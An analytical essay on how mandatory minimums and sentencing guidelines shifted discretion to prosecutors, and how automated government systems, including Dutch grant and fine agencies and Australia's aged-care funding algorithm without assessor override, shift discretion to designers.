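Prosecutors often decide which defendants face a mandatory minimum, so researchers can study how prosecutors respond by looking at cases that barely qualify for one or barely fall short.

In the 1990s several states passed three-strikes laws, which impose very long sentences on people who commit another crime after earlier serious convictions. Bjerk (2005), in *Making the Crime Fit the Penalty*, found that prosecutors became significantly more likely to pursue some people arrested for crimes covered by these laws for lesser crimes that were not covered. This softened the laws, much as Michigan's prosecutors had softened the penalty for armed robbery in the 1950s. Prosecutors therefore chose who escaped a penalty that legislators had intended to be automatic.

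Prosecutors can also use a heavy penalty just by threatening it. In *The Role of Discretion in the Criminal Justice System*, Kessler and Piehl (1998) studied Proposition 8, a 1982 California ballot measure that lengthened sentences for repeat offenders convicted of certain serious crimes. Sentences rose for people charged with those crimes, and also for people charged with similar crimes that the measure did not cover. Kessler and Piehl attribute the second increase to prosecutors, who can get a longer sentence on a lighter charge by threatening the heavier one. If they are right, studies that look only at defendants sentenced under a new law will underestimate how much power it gives prosecutors.

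Drug weights provide the clearest evidence of officials adjusting a case to fit a rule. In 2010 the Fair Sentencing Act raised the amount of crack cocaine that triggers a federal ten-year minimum from 50 grams to 280. Tuttle (2025), in *Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing*, found that the share of cases sentenced at 280 grams rose sharply after the change, and rose more for Black and Hispanic defendants than for white ones.

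The new cluster at 280 grams appeared in the weights used in court but not in the amounts that local and federal agencies seized. Tuttle checked the seizures to test whether dealers had their own reasons to prefer that amount, which is close to ten ounces. StatsChat (2020), a statistics blog that discussed an earlier version of the paper, quoted this check and questioned why ten-ounce loads would suddenly have become popular when the law changed.

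Tuttle (2018), in *Bunching at Punishment Cliffs*, also found that the missing cases came from below the threshold, which means that someone had moved lighter cases up to it. If prosecutors had been rounding down out of mercy, the cases would have been missing from above it. Congress had tried to spare these defendants the ten-year minimum, but some prosecutors used their control of the weight to keep it in place for them. StatsChat's summary attributes the practice to a substantial minority of prosecutors, so most apparently did not do this.

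Prosecutors seem to adjust drug weights less when doing so is harder. Cooper's *The Power of Minimum Sentencing* compared the tenures of different US Attorneys and found that minority defendants bore more of the burden when weights clustered more heavily at the mandatory-minimum threshold. It also used a disagreement between federal appeal courts over charging law, which made weights harder to manipulate in some regions than in others. The First Step Act of 2018 reduced the expected sentence under a mandatory minimum, but it narrowed racial gaps only in the regions where manipulation was harder. This suggests that courts can limit how much discretion shifts to prosecutors by making it harder for them to establish the weight they want.

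Drug weights are only one way to reach a mandatory minimum. Rehavi and Starr (2014), in *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences*, followed federal cases from arrest to sentence. Black defendants received sentences almost 10% longer than those of comparable white defendants arrested for the same crimes. Prosecutors' initial charges explained most of this gap, especially charges carrying mandatory minimums. Black arrestees' odds of facing such a charge were 1.75 times those of similar white arrestees. Starr (2012), in *A good reason to do away with mandatory minimums?*, concluded that it may be easier to change the law than to change prosecutors. These findings show that prosecutors used discretion unequally, but they don't measure how much discretion prosecutors had before Congress passed the minimums, so on their own they can't establish that the minimums moved discretion from judges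 to prosecutors.

Other evidence suggests that the charge matters less than these studies imply. In 2013 the Justice Department told prosecutors in a memo not to charge mandatory minimums against some lower-level drug defendants. A study summarised in the American Judges Association's *(How Much) Do Mandatory Minimums Matter* (2020) found no evidence that the memo reduced racial disparity. Many of the defendants who qualified were already getting sentences below the minimum through two exceptions in the statute. The memo also left the federal sentencing guidelines unchanged, and these are tied to the same drug quantities. A prosecutor who gives up the mandatory charge may therefore change the final sentence very little.

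Prosecutors who openly try to avoid applying a harsh law to a whole class of defendants can also meet resistance. According to *Prosecutorial Reform and the Myth of Individualized Enforcement* (2025), judges in California have thwarted prosecutors' policies against using three-strikes penalties. In some offices, junior prosecutors have defied their reformist bosses in charging papers and in court. The prosecutors Bjerk studied were much harder to stop because they made exceptions case by case.

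### What happened when judges got their discretion back?

In 2005 the federal courts in effect began the same experiment in reverse. A jury had convicted Freddie Booker of possessing at least 50 grams of crack cocaine with intent to sell, for which the guidelines allowed a sentence of up to 262 months. The judge found that Booker had dealt in another 566 grams and had obstructed justice, and sentenced him to 360 months. In *United States v. Booker*, the Supreme Court held that the longer sentence violated his right to a jury trial, following its reasoning in Blakely's case the year before.

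The Court struck out the provision that made the guidelines binding, rather than keeping them binding and requiring juries to find the extra facts. Justice Stephen Breyer, who had helped write the guidelines, wrote that part of the decision. Federal judges must still calculate the guideline range and take it into account, but they may sentence outside it if an appeals court would consider the result reasonable. *Booker* did not affect mandatory minimums.

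If binding guidelines moved discretion from judges to prosecutors, advisory ones should have moved some of it back. A judge who thought the prosecutor's charge led to too harsh a range could now go below it. Most researchers have instead asked whether judges with more freedom treated Black and white defendants less equally. Their answers depend heavily on how much of the inequality they attribute to prosecutors.

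The Sentencing Commission reported that racial gaps had grown after *Booker* and linked the growth to judges' wider discretion. The Justice Roundtable, an advocacy coalition, replied in a fact sheet, *USSC Report on Racial Disparity Is Flawed and Being Misused* (2018), that the Commission had failed to account for mandatory minimums, for racial disparities in charging and bargaining, and for guideline rules that fall more heavily on Black defendants.

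The coalition had an interest in the outcome, but *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity* (Starr and Rehavi, 2013) makes a similar criticism of sentencing research in general. Most studies compare defendants who face the same recommended sentence. That recommendation depends on charging, bargaining and fact-finding, so the comparison misses any inequality that arises at those stages. Suppose the police arrest two men for the same conduct. The prosecutor charges one with an offence that carries a recommended sentence of 120 months and the other with an offence that carries 60, and the judge follows the guidelines both times. A study of the sentencing stage would report no disparity.

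Starr and Rehavi therefore started from the arrest. They also looked for a sudden change at the time of the decision, to separate its effect from existing trends. They found no evidence that *Booker* had increased racial disparity. Joshua Fischman and Max Schanzenbach, in *Racial Disparities Under the Federal Sentencing Guidelines* (2012), compared several periods in which the courts or Congress had tightened or loosened the guidelines. Racial gaps stayed about the same or narrowed when judges gained discretion. The gaps widened after *Booker*, but they attributed this mainly to mandatory minimums, which had become more important.

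Crystal Yang's findings in *Free at Last?* (2015) were less favourable to judges. After *Booker*, Black defendants' sentences grew by almost two months relative to those of white defendants, or about 4% of the average sentence. Yang linked more than 400,000 defendants to their judges and found larger gaps among judges appointed after the decision, who had never sentenced anyone under binding guidelines. This is evidence that judges contributed to the gap. Yang also found that prosecutors responded to judges' new freedom by charging Black defendants with longer mandatory minimums.

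The dispute over judges is still open, but all three studies attribute some of the racial gap to mandatory minimums. By making the guidelines advisory, *Booker* weakened prosecutors' control over cases without a mandatory minimum, but it can also make the decision to charge one matter more. Suppose two defendants both face a guideline range that starts at 120 months, and the prosecutor charges only one of them with an offence that carries a 120-month minimum. Under binding guidelines, both would normally get at least 120 months, so the extra charge would make little difference. Under advisory guidelines, a judge who thinks 80 months is enough can give that sentence only to the defendant without the extra charge, so the prosecutor's decision adds 40 months to the other defendant's sentence.

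### Which rules moved discretion?

Vance and Oleson recount that in 1979 Lagoy, Hussey and Kramer predicted that how much power prosecutors gained over sentences would depend on how tightly the law restricted judges and how severe the penalties were.

Most of the later evidence fits this prediction. Mandatory minimums combine tight restriction with severe penalties, and researchers have found prosecutors responding to them by steering defendants away from three-strikes laws, moving drug weights up to a threshold, and probably using heavy charges to get longer sentences on lighter charges. The binding federal guidelines came close to the same combination because their ranges were narrow and Congress had tied many drug sentences to mandatory minimums. State guidelines barely changed how prosecutors behaved. Minnesota's prosecutors did not bargain more overall, DC's changed their practices only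 slightly, and Ohio's reduced charges somewhat more often, which is the one result not expected from the prediction. Indiana's jump in plea bargaining is larger but the hardest to interpret.

The common claim that sentencing reform "largely" moved discretion to prosecutors is therefore too broad. It is most plausible for mandatory minimums, but even there no study has measured how much of the discretion judges lost went to prosecutors and how much the legislature kept by fixing the penalty. For state guidelines, the direct tests point to little or no change in prosecutors' behaviour, although prosecutors' influence relative to judges probably grew wherever the sentencing ranges were narrow.

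Frase suggested in 1999 that the state systems had caused so little trouble because they had moderate penalties, few mandatory minimums and guidelines that judges could depart from. Under those conditions, he thought, a prosecutor's decision would rarely force a judge to impose a sentence that the judge strongly disapproved of, whereas this seemed to happen often in the federal courts.

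## Does automation move discretion in the same way?

Automation can remove the official from a case altogether, whereas sentencing guidelines restricted judges but left them facing defendants in court. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, the standard account of this change, the Dutch scholars Bovens and Zouridis (2002) argued that when a large agency computerises, the people who design its systems gain the discretion that its front-line officials lose. They confined the claim to "decision-making factories", meaning agencies that process thousands of similar cases under one body of law, and left open whether it also held for work such as teaching, nursing and policing.

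### From the street to the system

Bovens and Zouridis borrowed the term "street-level bureaucracy" from the political scientist Michael Lipsky, who argued in a 1980 book that officials who deal directly with the public make policy through their daily decisions. In a screen-level bureaucracy, those officials work through fixed electronic forms and decision trees, which leave them little choice. In a system-level bureaucracy, software handles routine cases from start to finish. The remaining staff build the system, manage it, or answer questions and complaints.

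The Dutch student grants office moved from the first of these forms towards the third. Its officials once decided whether an applicant was gifted enough and poor enough for a grant, and how much to pay. They knew most of the students and sometimes phoned them to ask how they were getting on. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept bad accounts, and might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department sometimes saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for a degree.

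Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. Each automated step forced the office to standardise the step before it. A standard letter needs standard categories of decision, which require the same facts about every applicant. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for each grant, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. A 1986 law then set out the assessment in detail, and clerks who typed in forms replaced the officials. From the mid-1990s students increasingly entered their own data, so the clerks began to disappear too. An official looked at an application only if the student objected to the result.

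Traffic fines are a better test of the hydraulic thesis, because the old process had the same chain of officials as a criminal case. Until 1990, a police officer who stopped a speeding driver could give only a warning. If the driver got a ticket and refused to pay, a prosecutor could demand more, accept less or drop the matter, and a judge decided any case that went further. A new system then made these offences administrative. Cameras now photograph the number plate, and a central collection agency's computers turn the data into a fixed fine. A prosecutor sees the case only if the driver appeals, and can no longer treat a missing road sign as a reason to reduce the fine.

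The Dutch reform took case-by-case judgment away from the police officer, the prosecutor and the judge, so no front-line official was left to exercise it. American sentencing reformers had restricted judges but not prosecutors, so discretion could easily shift to prosecutors. The Dutch police still choose where to put the cameras, but that choice applies to everyone who drives past.

Bovens and Zouridis concluded that discretionary power had moved to system designers, including software designers, legal policy staff and IT experts. Laws contain vague terms, and somebody has to give each one an exact meaning before a computer can apply it. For example, when the grants agency coded the rules on travel expenses, it chose a reading of the law that an administrative court later rejected.

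But new laws accompanied the software in both cases, so some of the officials' discretion went to the legislature, which set the fine for a given speed in advance. Bovens and Zouridis did not try to measure how much went to lawmakers and how much to designers.

### More designers, and longer chains

Eighteen years later, *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) kept the central claim but described a larger and more scattered group of designers. Agencies had linked their systems into chains. When Dutch parents register a birth with their municipality, the data go to the Social Insurance Bank, which prepares an application for child benefit. Its decision then prompts another agency to start work on a means-tested supplement. In 2014, software made 77% of the child benefit decisions. It also settled about 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year, and each tax decision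 set an official income figure for other agencies to use. One agency's definition of income can therefore determine what another agency pays.

After several expensive failures with large software systems, some agencies had also turned to small teams that made frequent minor changes. The traffic fines agency put a group of developers in a separate building and let them propose their own improvements. Agencies had hired data analysts to look for patterns, such as signs of tax fraud. Rules about fraud risk already determined which tax returns an official would check, and the tax authority planned to replace those rules with data analysis. Analysts would then influence even the discretion officials keep, because officials can use judgment only on the cases the system sends them.

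Zouridis and colleagues qualified the claim in two ways. Officials can still influence results in complicated areas of law through the information they enter, and ministers and senior managers keep their formal authority because they must approve each new application or link between agencies. That approval may not restrain designers much. The child benefit and tax systems had grown over so many years that even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the process, which makes it hard for managers to assess those rules.

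### Softening a rule for one person

People can bend a written rule more easily than an encoded one. In *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, Dedyaev (2026) writes that a front-line official could soften a rule in an individual case, but softening an encoded rule means redesigning the system.

Suppose a claimant would lose a benefit for sending in a form two days late. A caseworker who learns that the claimant was in hospital can accept the form and still refuse the next late one. To get the same result, the designer of an automated system has to create an exception for hospital stays, decide what counts as proof, and add a question to everyone's form. A claimant whose form was late because their house burned down would still lose the benefit until someone added an exception for fires.

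The asymmetry also protects people, because an official who can soften a rule for one applicant can harden it for another. Cars or sewing cannot count against a student if the software has no information about them. Bovens and Zouridis thought automation replaced the arbitrariness of biased officials with the arbitrariness of a rule that ignores relevant circumstances. One of their remedies was the hardship clause, which allows exceptions when the normal result would be plainly unjust. In an automated system, this requires an official who can override the result. Australian aged-care assessors lost this kind of power.

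Changing a rule for everyone can be easy for the people who control the system. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used software that recommended whether to detain or release people. Talbert (2026) writes in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* that the agency removed the "release" recommendation by changing the system's configuration. One study estimated that this cut releases by half.

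It can be much harder for outsiders to get a harmful rule removed. Michigan's MiDAS system, built to detect unemployment benefit fraud, produced false fraud accusations against tens of thousands of people. According to Dedyaev, a single administrative decision started the system, but reversing it took nine years and a $20 million settlement. MiDAS is one of only six cases in the study, and the nine years reflect slow litigation as well as any difficulty in changing software.

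### The designer and the prosecutor

A prosecutor decides after the crime, with a named suspect and a file of evidence, while a designer decides in advance, for people who may not have applied yet. If discretion means freedom to choose among lawful outcomes *in a case*, the designer has none, because there is no case. The designer's power is closer to that of the commissioners who wrote Minnesota's sentencing grid. Bovens and Zouridis partly accepted this. They called designers the new equivalent of street-level officials, but also said that designers were in effect drafting rules. McCann (2023), in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, argues that the algorithm is not a site of discretion either, and that the danger lies in how automation changes relations between existing actors.

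Because designers do not know the people affected, they cannot easily favour or punish an individual, though they can still disadvantage a group. They also cannot bargain as prosecutors do, since a speed camera gives them no way to offer a driver a lighter charge. Alschuler feared that fixed sentences would make mercy something defendants had to bargain for, but in a fully automated system with no override, nobody could get mercy even by bargaining.

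The two also differ in scale, since a charging decision usually affects one defendant, while a single line in the Dutch tax software could affect almost ten million returns a year. Some mistakes are harder to notice in software because it applies them to everyone. If one caseworker misreads the rule on travel expenses, colleagues who read it correctly will reach different results, and the inconsistency may expose the error. But once a court rejects the reading built into the software, the agency can correct it for everyone at once, which no court could do for thousands of separate plea bargains.

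Software can in practice hide designers' choices even from the courts, although an agency could make those choices easier to see than plea bargains by publishing its whole decision tree, as Bovens and Zouridis recommended. Talbert's main example is eCAT, a program that American disability examiners must use for first decisions on claims. It takes them through a fixed series of screens and produces the written explanation that judges later review. If the program leaves out a lawful line of reasoning, the explanation does not show that an examiner could have used it. In one update, the Social Security Administration stopped examiners from inadvertently basing a decision on a particular rule, without amending the regulation. An outsider reading the regulation would not have known about the change, though it may only have prevented mistakes, and Talbert does not estimate how many claims it affected.

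A defendant can contest a decision by refusing the prosecutor's offer and risking a trial. A claimant can appeal against the result and may win, as happened with the Dutch travel expenses, but first has to suspect that the coded rule is wrong. Voters also have more control over some prosecutors than over software developers, who do not stand for election, although the minister above them may. Ravid and Haim (2022), in *Progressive Algorithms*, describe elected American prosecutors who have set out to reform criminal justice.

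The analogy works best for screen-level bureaucracy. Like a federal judge under the binding guidelines, a Dutch grants officer who accepted the computer's proposal was formally making a decision that other people had largely settled.

The comparison with sentencing is less useful for explaining who gains power. Prosecutors and judges belong to separate institutions, but designers usually work for the agency whose officials lose discretion, or for a vendor under contract to it, so power tends to move up the organisation. The closer parallels in sentencing are the transfer of discretion from judges to the commissions that wrote the guidelines, and the Justice Department's attempts to control local prosecutors' offices.

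### What stays with front-line officials

Some researchers doubt that the power moves up so completely. *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* (Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues, 2020) applies a theory by the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a state-owned industrial monopoly in France. Its factories ran on rigid rules, but the rules could not govern machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers knew how to repair the machines, so they could largely decide how and when to do it, and this gave them considerable power over everyone else. Crozier concluded that strict rules move discretion to whoever controls what remains uncertain.

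Of the theories applied to algorithms, this one is closest to hydraulic displacement. It improves on the brake-fluid simile because it predicts where discretion will go without assuming that the total stays the same. In sentencing, it predicts that discretion moves to the prosecutor, because the grid determined almost everything except the charge and the facts. In an automated system, it may point to a designer, but also to the front-line official who enters the data or handles the exceptions.

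In a 2007 Dutch study, Jorna and Wagenaar concluded that a computer system for allocating subsidies had concealed social workers' discretion rather than moved it. The system recorded the social workers' decisions but not how much discretion went into them, according to Goldsmith and Yang's summary in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025). Something similar can happen with tools that only advise. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites fieldwork by Brayne and Christin in a police department and a criminal court, where such tools tended to push discretion into less visible parts of the organisation. In a Norwegian court, by contrast, Busch found in 2017 that technology had no undue influence on officials' discretion. *Digital Discretion* attributes this result partly to the social complexity of the cases.

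de Boer and Raaphorst (2021), in *Automation and discretion*, tested the effect on officials more directly by surveying 549 inspectors at the Dutch food and product safety authority. Eighty-two of them used INSPECT, a new system that took an inspector's observations and produced a verdict, which could include a fine. Inspectors needed a supervisor's permission to depart from it. De Boer and Raaphorst expected users to feel less free, and therefore to apply the rules more strictly and pay less attention to the circumstances and to other people's opinions.

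Inspectors who used INSPECT reported less freedom and a stricter style than those who did not. But they also reported taking more account of other people's views, such as those of fellow inspectors, and they were about as willing as the others to explain the rules and consider mitigating circumstances. Feeling less free did not explain the differences in style.

These results are weak evidence for either side. The findings on freedom and on other people's views were significant only at the 10% level, and using INSPECT accounted for only about 1% of the variation in how free inspectors felt. The only measure of freedom was a question about whether working with the authority's intervention policy "feels like a harness in which I cannot easily move". The survey ran only once, so it cannot show that INSPECT caused the differences. It also had no question about whether anyone else had gained the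 freedom that inspectors felt they had lost. The minister stopped the project in April 2019 because of high costs and poor management.

Petersen, Christensen and Hildebrandt (2020), in *The Role of Discretion in the Age of Automation*, questioned whether discretion is something a designer could take over. They spent four weeks with child protection staff in a Danish municipality, observing five social workers and interviewing 13 people. In 2018 the Danish government adopted a policy of "digital-ready legislation", which replaces discretion with objective criteria wherever possible so that computers can process cases. Its supporters tended to regard discretion as an individual official's subjective choice.

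Petersen and colleagues found that discretion was mostly collective. Social workers discussed difficult cases at team meetings and needed a manager's approval to spend money. One social worker recommended taking several children from their parents, but the committee that had to approve the removal refused. She and her managers then went to a national appeals board, which asked for an investigation of the parents' abilities. The committee agreed only after seeing the result. A designer who replaced the social worker would have taken over only one part of that decision.

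Parts of the law were also hard to code. A computer can enforce the four-month deadline for examining a child's situation, but it is much harder to program the duty to do so "as gently as possible". However, the researchers observed social workers before any of their decisions were automated, so the study shows what a designer would have to replace, but not whether discretion would survive. Some of the work they saw was also less collective, as each social worker had a personal way of keeping records, which made it hard for colleagues to find documents.

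Child protection is very different from student grants and speeding fines, so these findings are compatible with the original Dutch claim, which covered only high-volume decisions under detailed rules. Even in those decisions, several people can influence the result. The table lists the main choices that can change outcomes in an automated system and who usually makes them. A vendor may make several of these choices if the agency buys its system ready-made.

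| Point of control | What it settles | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the system should predict or achieve | Ministers and senior managers |
| Coded rule | What a vague legal term means in practice | Legal policy staff and software developers |
| Choice of data | Which records the system uses and links | Information managers and data analysts |
| Data entry | What the system records about a person | Applicants and front-line officials |
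| Threshold | The score that triggers a consequence, such as a fraud check | Senior managers, with advice from data analysts |
| Prompt | The written instructions that a language model receives for a task | Agency staff or the vendor |
| Override | Whether a different result replaces the system's | Front-line officials or supervisors, if the system allows it |
| Appeal | Whether a disputed result stands | Reviewing officials, tribunals and courts |

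## What happened when Australian aged-care assessors lost their override?

Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has determined how much public money an older Australian receives for help at home. Assessors still interview applicants, but they may not change the algorithm's result. The algorithm is part of the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire that assessors fill in for Support at Home, a new programme that pays for services such as nursing and cleaning.

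### From an interview to a funding level

Two front-line officials handle each application. An assessor interviews the older person, which can take three hours if their needs are complex, and enters the answers in the IAT. About 24% of assessments happen by phone. The assessor may also use some of the tool's 11 standard clinical tests, such as those for memory or mobility. A second official, the assessment delegate, then makes the legally binding decision.

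The algorithm processes the assessor's answers in three layers, according to internal emails and briefing notes released under freedom of information law as the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026). The first layer identifies what the person can and cannot do. The second considers how well their needs are already being met, and the third adds "compounding factors" that make their situation more complex than that of someone with similar abilities and support. The result is one of the eight funding levels listed in GEN Aged Care Data's *Support at Home Program*, a place in a separate home support programme, or no ongoing help. Another algorithm assigns a priority category.

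The department insists that the process is rule-based and not artificial intelligence, according to HelloCare (2025), an aged-care news site. That description fits the first two layers, but the third uses regression equations, which are statistical formulas that give each factor a numerical weight.

Assessors can also type notes about the person, but the algorithm doesn't use them. A note explaining why the recorded answers understate someone's needs can influence the support plan written afterwards, but not the amount of funding for it. At a Senate hearing on the tool, reported in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, Senator David Pocock asked how important the notes could be if they had no bearing on the level of care. Julia Atkinson, a department official, replied that an assessment was about more than the level of care.

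When Pocock also asked what the delegates were for, Atkinson said they checked that assessors had filled in the tool as they had been trained to. She said the assessor's own decision was to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers described the person accurately. Front-line officials are therefore responsible for the facts, while other people have decided in advance how much money each combination of facts brings.

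### The case for consistency

Greg Pugh, the official in charge of home support, told the hearing that the old system wasn't working. He said assessors had so much discretion that people with similar clinical needs often got vastly different help, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Home Care Packages were the main form of funding under that system. In 2024–25, assessors approved about 20 to 25% of them at the highest of four levels, but in some jurisdictions the share was as high as 60%. He also said some people had received more money than they needed, and pointed to A$4 billion of package funding that had built up unspent.

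Frankel made much the same complaint about judges, but had better evidence for it, because the judges in the Second Circuit study all read the same files. Pugh's percentages compare different assessors who saw different people. A region with older or sicker applicants would have more top-level packages even if every assessor applied the same standard. Only a very large difference in need could explain 60% in one place and 25% or less nationally, so some inconsistency is likely, but the raw shares don't show how much. The unspent money is also ambiguous, because people may have been given too much, or no local provider may have had staff to send.

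At least for now, two people with the same needs can also receive different amounts if an assessor set one person's level before the change and the algorithm set the other's after it. This can happen because the department moved people with existing packages into Support at Home without reassessing them, which Atkinson said would not have been practical.

### Who took the override away?

Work on the tool began in 2020. In February 2021 a royal commission, a public inquiry, recommended replacing the two existing aged-care assessment processes with one. In 2022 Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which assessors practised on actors playing older people and could override the tool's result.

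Lynda Henderson, an aged-care consultant, served on the working group that helped design the tool. According to HelloCare (2026), she says the group meant it to incorporate assessors' notes and adjustments, and she regards the finished system as a fundamental betrayal. Henderson now receives home care herself and says her costs have risen, so she has a personal interest in the dispute. But the override in the Flinders trial supports her account of the group's plans.

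Senators heard that the government decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, delivered in May 2024. Pugh would say only that the decision was "made by government", and he could not tell the committee when ministers were first briefed on the possible use of an algorithm. Senators did not learn which minister proposed removing the override or on what advice.

The department did not prepare assessors for the change. A year after that budget, its May 2025 guide still said assessors could accept or adjust the tool's results. The new restriction appeared in version 8.1 of the assessment manual, which the department scheduled for release on 31 October 2025, the day before the new system started. Assessors could still override the tool to recommend a place in a residential home or short-term help such as end-of-life care, but they could no longer move someone staying at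 home from, say, level 3 to level 4.

The department's draft announcement listed this change sixth among eight updates to the manual, after a new definition of homelessness. Its talking points for calls to the assessment organisations described the update as a clarification. The questions and answers prepared with them were blunter. One question began "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement", and the suggested answer was that assessors would use their clinical judgment to complete the questionnaire.

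The software kept its override function because assessors still needed it for residential care and the short-term programmes. The department planned to monitor its use and raise any misuse with assessors' employers through contract management, although it promised to be supportive while everyone adjusted. The employers had good reason to cooperate. In December 2024 the department had awarded assessment organisations five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*. Unlike a Dutch speed camera, which leaves a police officer no way to reduce a fine, the software still allowed overrides, and assessors lost much of their discretion through a manual and their employers' contracts.

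The legal basis for the restriction was hard to see. The department relied on section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025, which sets out the criteria for each funding level. It considered the criteria so prescriptive that nobody may approve a level other than the one the tool produces. Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, objected that this rule does not mention overrides. Scarr sits on the Senate committee that scrutinises such rules, and had found the ban on page 37 of a user guide. He told the Senate that the committee had seen nothing to suggest that guidelines of this kind would follow.

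Scarr and the department can both be right, he about the wording and it about the effect, because a rule that specifies every criterion leaves no room for judgment even without explicitly excluding it. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, later agreed that assessors had no legal authority to replace the tool's decisions. But the senators who examined the rules evidently did not realise that the rules removed the override.

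The rules did not contain enough information to work out a person's funding. In an email of 19 October 2025, a department official told colleagues that the rules set out the algorithm's first two layers but not the regression equations in the third. Whoever chose those equations therefore influenced people's funding in a way that neither the senators who scrutinised the rules nor the assessors who had to accept the results could see.

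### Was the algorithm ready to replace a person?

In April 2023 the department began a three-month national trial of the tool. Assessors completed 22,002 assessments, a number the department has often cited in the algorithm's defence. But the trial was mainly meant to collect data for building a classification system, so it could not show how well the finished system would work.

Taylor Fry, a consultancy hired by the department, independently reviewed whether the trial data were complete, reliable and representative enough for building a classification system. It did not review the statistical modelling, and its scope did not include whether the system would perform well enough "to remove the role of a human decision-maker in the funding decision".

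Taylor Fry's reviewers assumed a more cautious plan than the one the government adopted. They mainly judged whether the data were good enough for a system that would run alongside human funding assessments in 2024–25 without directly determining anyone's funding. They thought it prudent to run it this way before funding depended on it. They also understood that the department would test the model extensively, and that the results would inform how much final responsibility a human kept. They urged the department not to rely on their opinion alone.

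They also found that some of the data were sparse. Fewer than 3% of participants completed the scales for incontinence or for depression in old age, probably because few met the criteria. Assessors rarely used the tests of memory and thinking in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them of their importance.

The algorithm also needed a standard for how much help a person should get. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* explains that experts supplied it by estimating how much support someone would need, based on their assessment answers. Clinical judgment therefore still influences every result, but the experts exercised it in advance. If they underestimated the needs of, for example, people with dementia who can still walk and dress, the algorithm may repeat the mistake for every such person in the country.

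Accounts differ on whether the algorithm was tested. The Aged Care Guide reported that senators heard at Senate estimates, where they question officials about spending, that the department had never trialled the algorithm before the rollout. They also heard that nobody had consulted providers or consumer advocates before the government removed the override. The department has since pointed to the 2023 trial and to more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25, which it used to adjust the algorithm.

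These accounts can be reconciled. The department built and revised the algorithm using answers to the tool's questions from a great many older people, but that is different from checking whether the funding levels it produces meet people's needs when no assessor can correct them. The Ombudsman also observed that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

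Open Forum adds that no studies have tested how well the integrated assessments predict the services people go on to use or what happens to them. It warns that each of the 11 clinical tests has its own error rate, and that these errors compound when the tests are combined. But errors in separate tests can also cancel out, so only a study of outcomes could show how accurate the whole tool is.

### What can assessors still change?

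Assessors can no longer override the result, but they still enter almost all the information it depends on. They decide how to record a hesitant answer about bathing, whether a daughter's visits count as reliable help, and which of the clinical tests a person needs. These choices mattered in the trial, where the department had to intervene partway through to get assessors to use the memory tests.

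An assessor who thinks a person deserves more help than the algorithm will give therefore has a reason to record greater needs. The hydraulic thesis predicts that assessors will do so, much as American lawyers misreported drug weights, and that their discretion will move from deciding the result to choosing which answers to record.

The department's published figures on reviews cannot show whether assessors do this, because an assessor and an older person who are both content with an inflated score have no reason to ask for a review. A better test would resemble Tuttle's work on crack cocaine. A researcher could look for scores that cluster just above the boundary between two funding levels, then compare them with scores from the 2023 trial. Assessors in the trial could not have been aiming for a Support at Home level, because the department was still collecting the data to define the levels.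 If the clusters appeared only after November 2025, assessors were probably adjusting their answers.

Assessors would have found this harder than lawyers did. The federal drug thresholds were public, and a lawyer needed to change only one number. An assessor who wanted a higher level had to guess how the algorithm would combine many answers, without being able to look up the regression equations in the rules. Delegates can also catch answers that look wrong, and by July 2026 the government had allowed them to return completed assessments with errors to the assessor. That change could give officials back some discretion, because a delegate who thinks a result is far too low has a reason to look harder for a mistake in the answers.

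### Reviews, complaints and the Ombudsman

An older person who disagrees with their funding level has 28 days from receiving the decision to ask the department in writing for a review. At the hearing on 1 April 2026 (Parliament of Australia, *Public Hearings*), Pugh said the department had registered around 800 requests for review of assessment organisations' decisions since 1 November 2025. It had finalised 181, and 24 of those had ended in a different decision.

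About 13% of the finished reviews therefore changed something, while more than three-quarters of the requests were still waiting. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often the algorithm gets a case wrong. People with serious illnesses or no family to help them may never ask for a review, and those who do ask are more likely than others to have a strong complaint. The requests could also concern decisions other than funding levels. A reviewer bound by the same rules can correct a wrong answer in the questionnaire but would have to accept the algorithm's new result. The figures do not separate mistakes in the answers from unsuitable results based on correct answers.

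Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had more than 150 examples of older people receiving incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Providers have a financial interest in higher funding, and a collection of complaints can't show how common the problem is, but this many examples are hard to dismiss as a handful of misunderstandings.

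The Ombudsman's involvement began in April 2026 and at first looked limited. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported on 15 April that the office was examining complaints about the assessment system but not the algorithm itself, an exclusion critics thought close to absurd. A week later, in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), the Australian Human Rights Commission welcomed a newly announced investigation into the use of the tool.

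The Ombudsman reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Assessors could not change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and the public information did not adequately explain how the answers produced the results. The Ombudsman wrote that without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box".

The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations from the royal commission into Robodebt, an earlier Australian scheme of automated welfare debts. The first was to give people affected by automated decisions a plain-language explanation and a way to seek review, and to make the business rules and algorithms public. The second was to have a body monitor and audit automated decisions.

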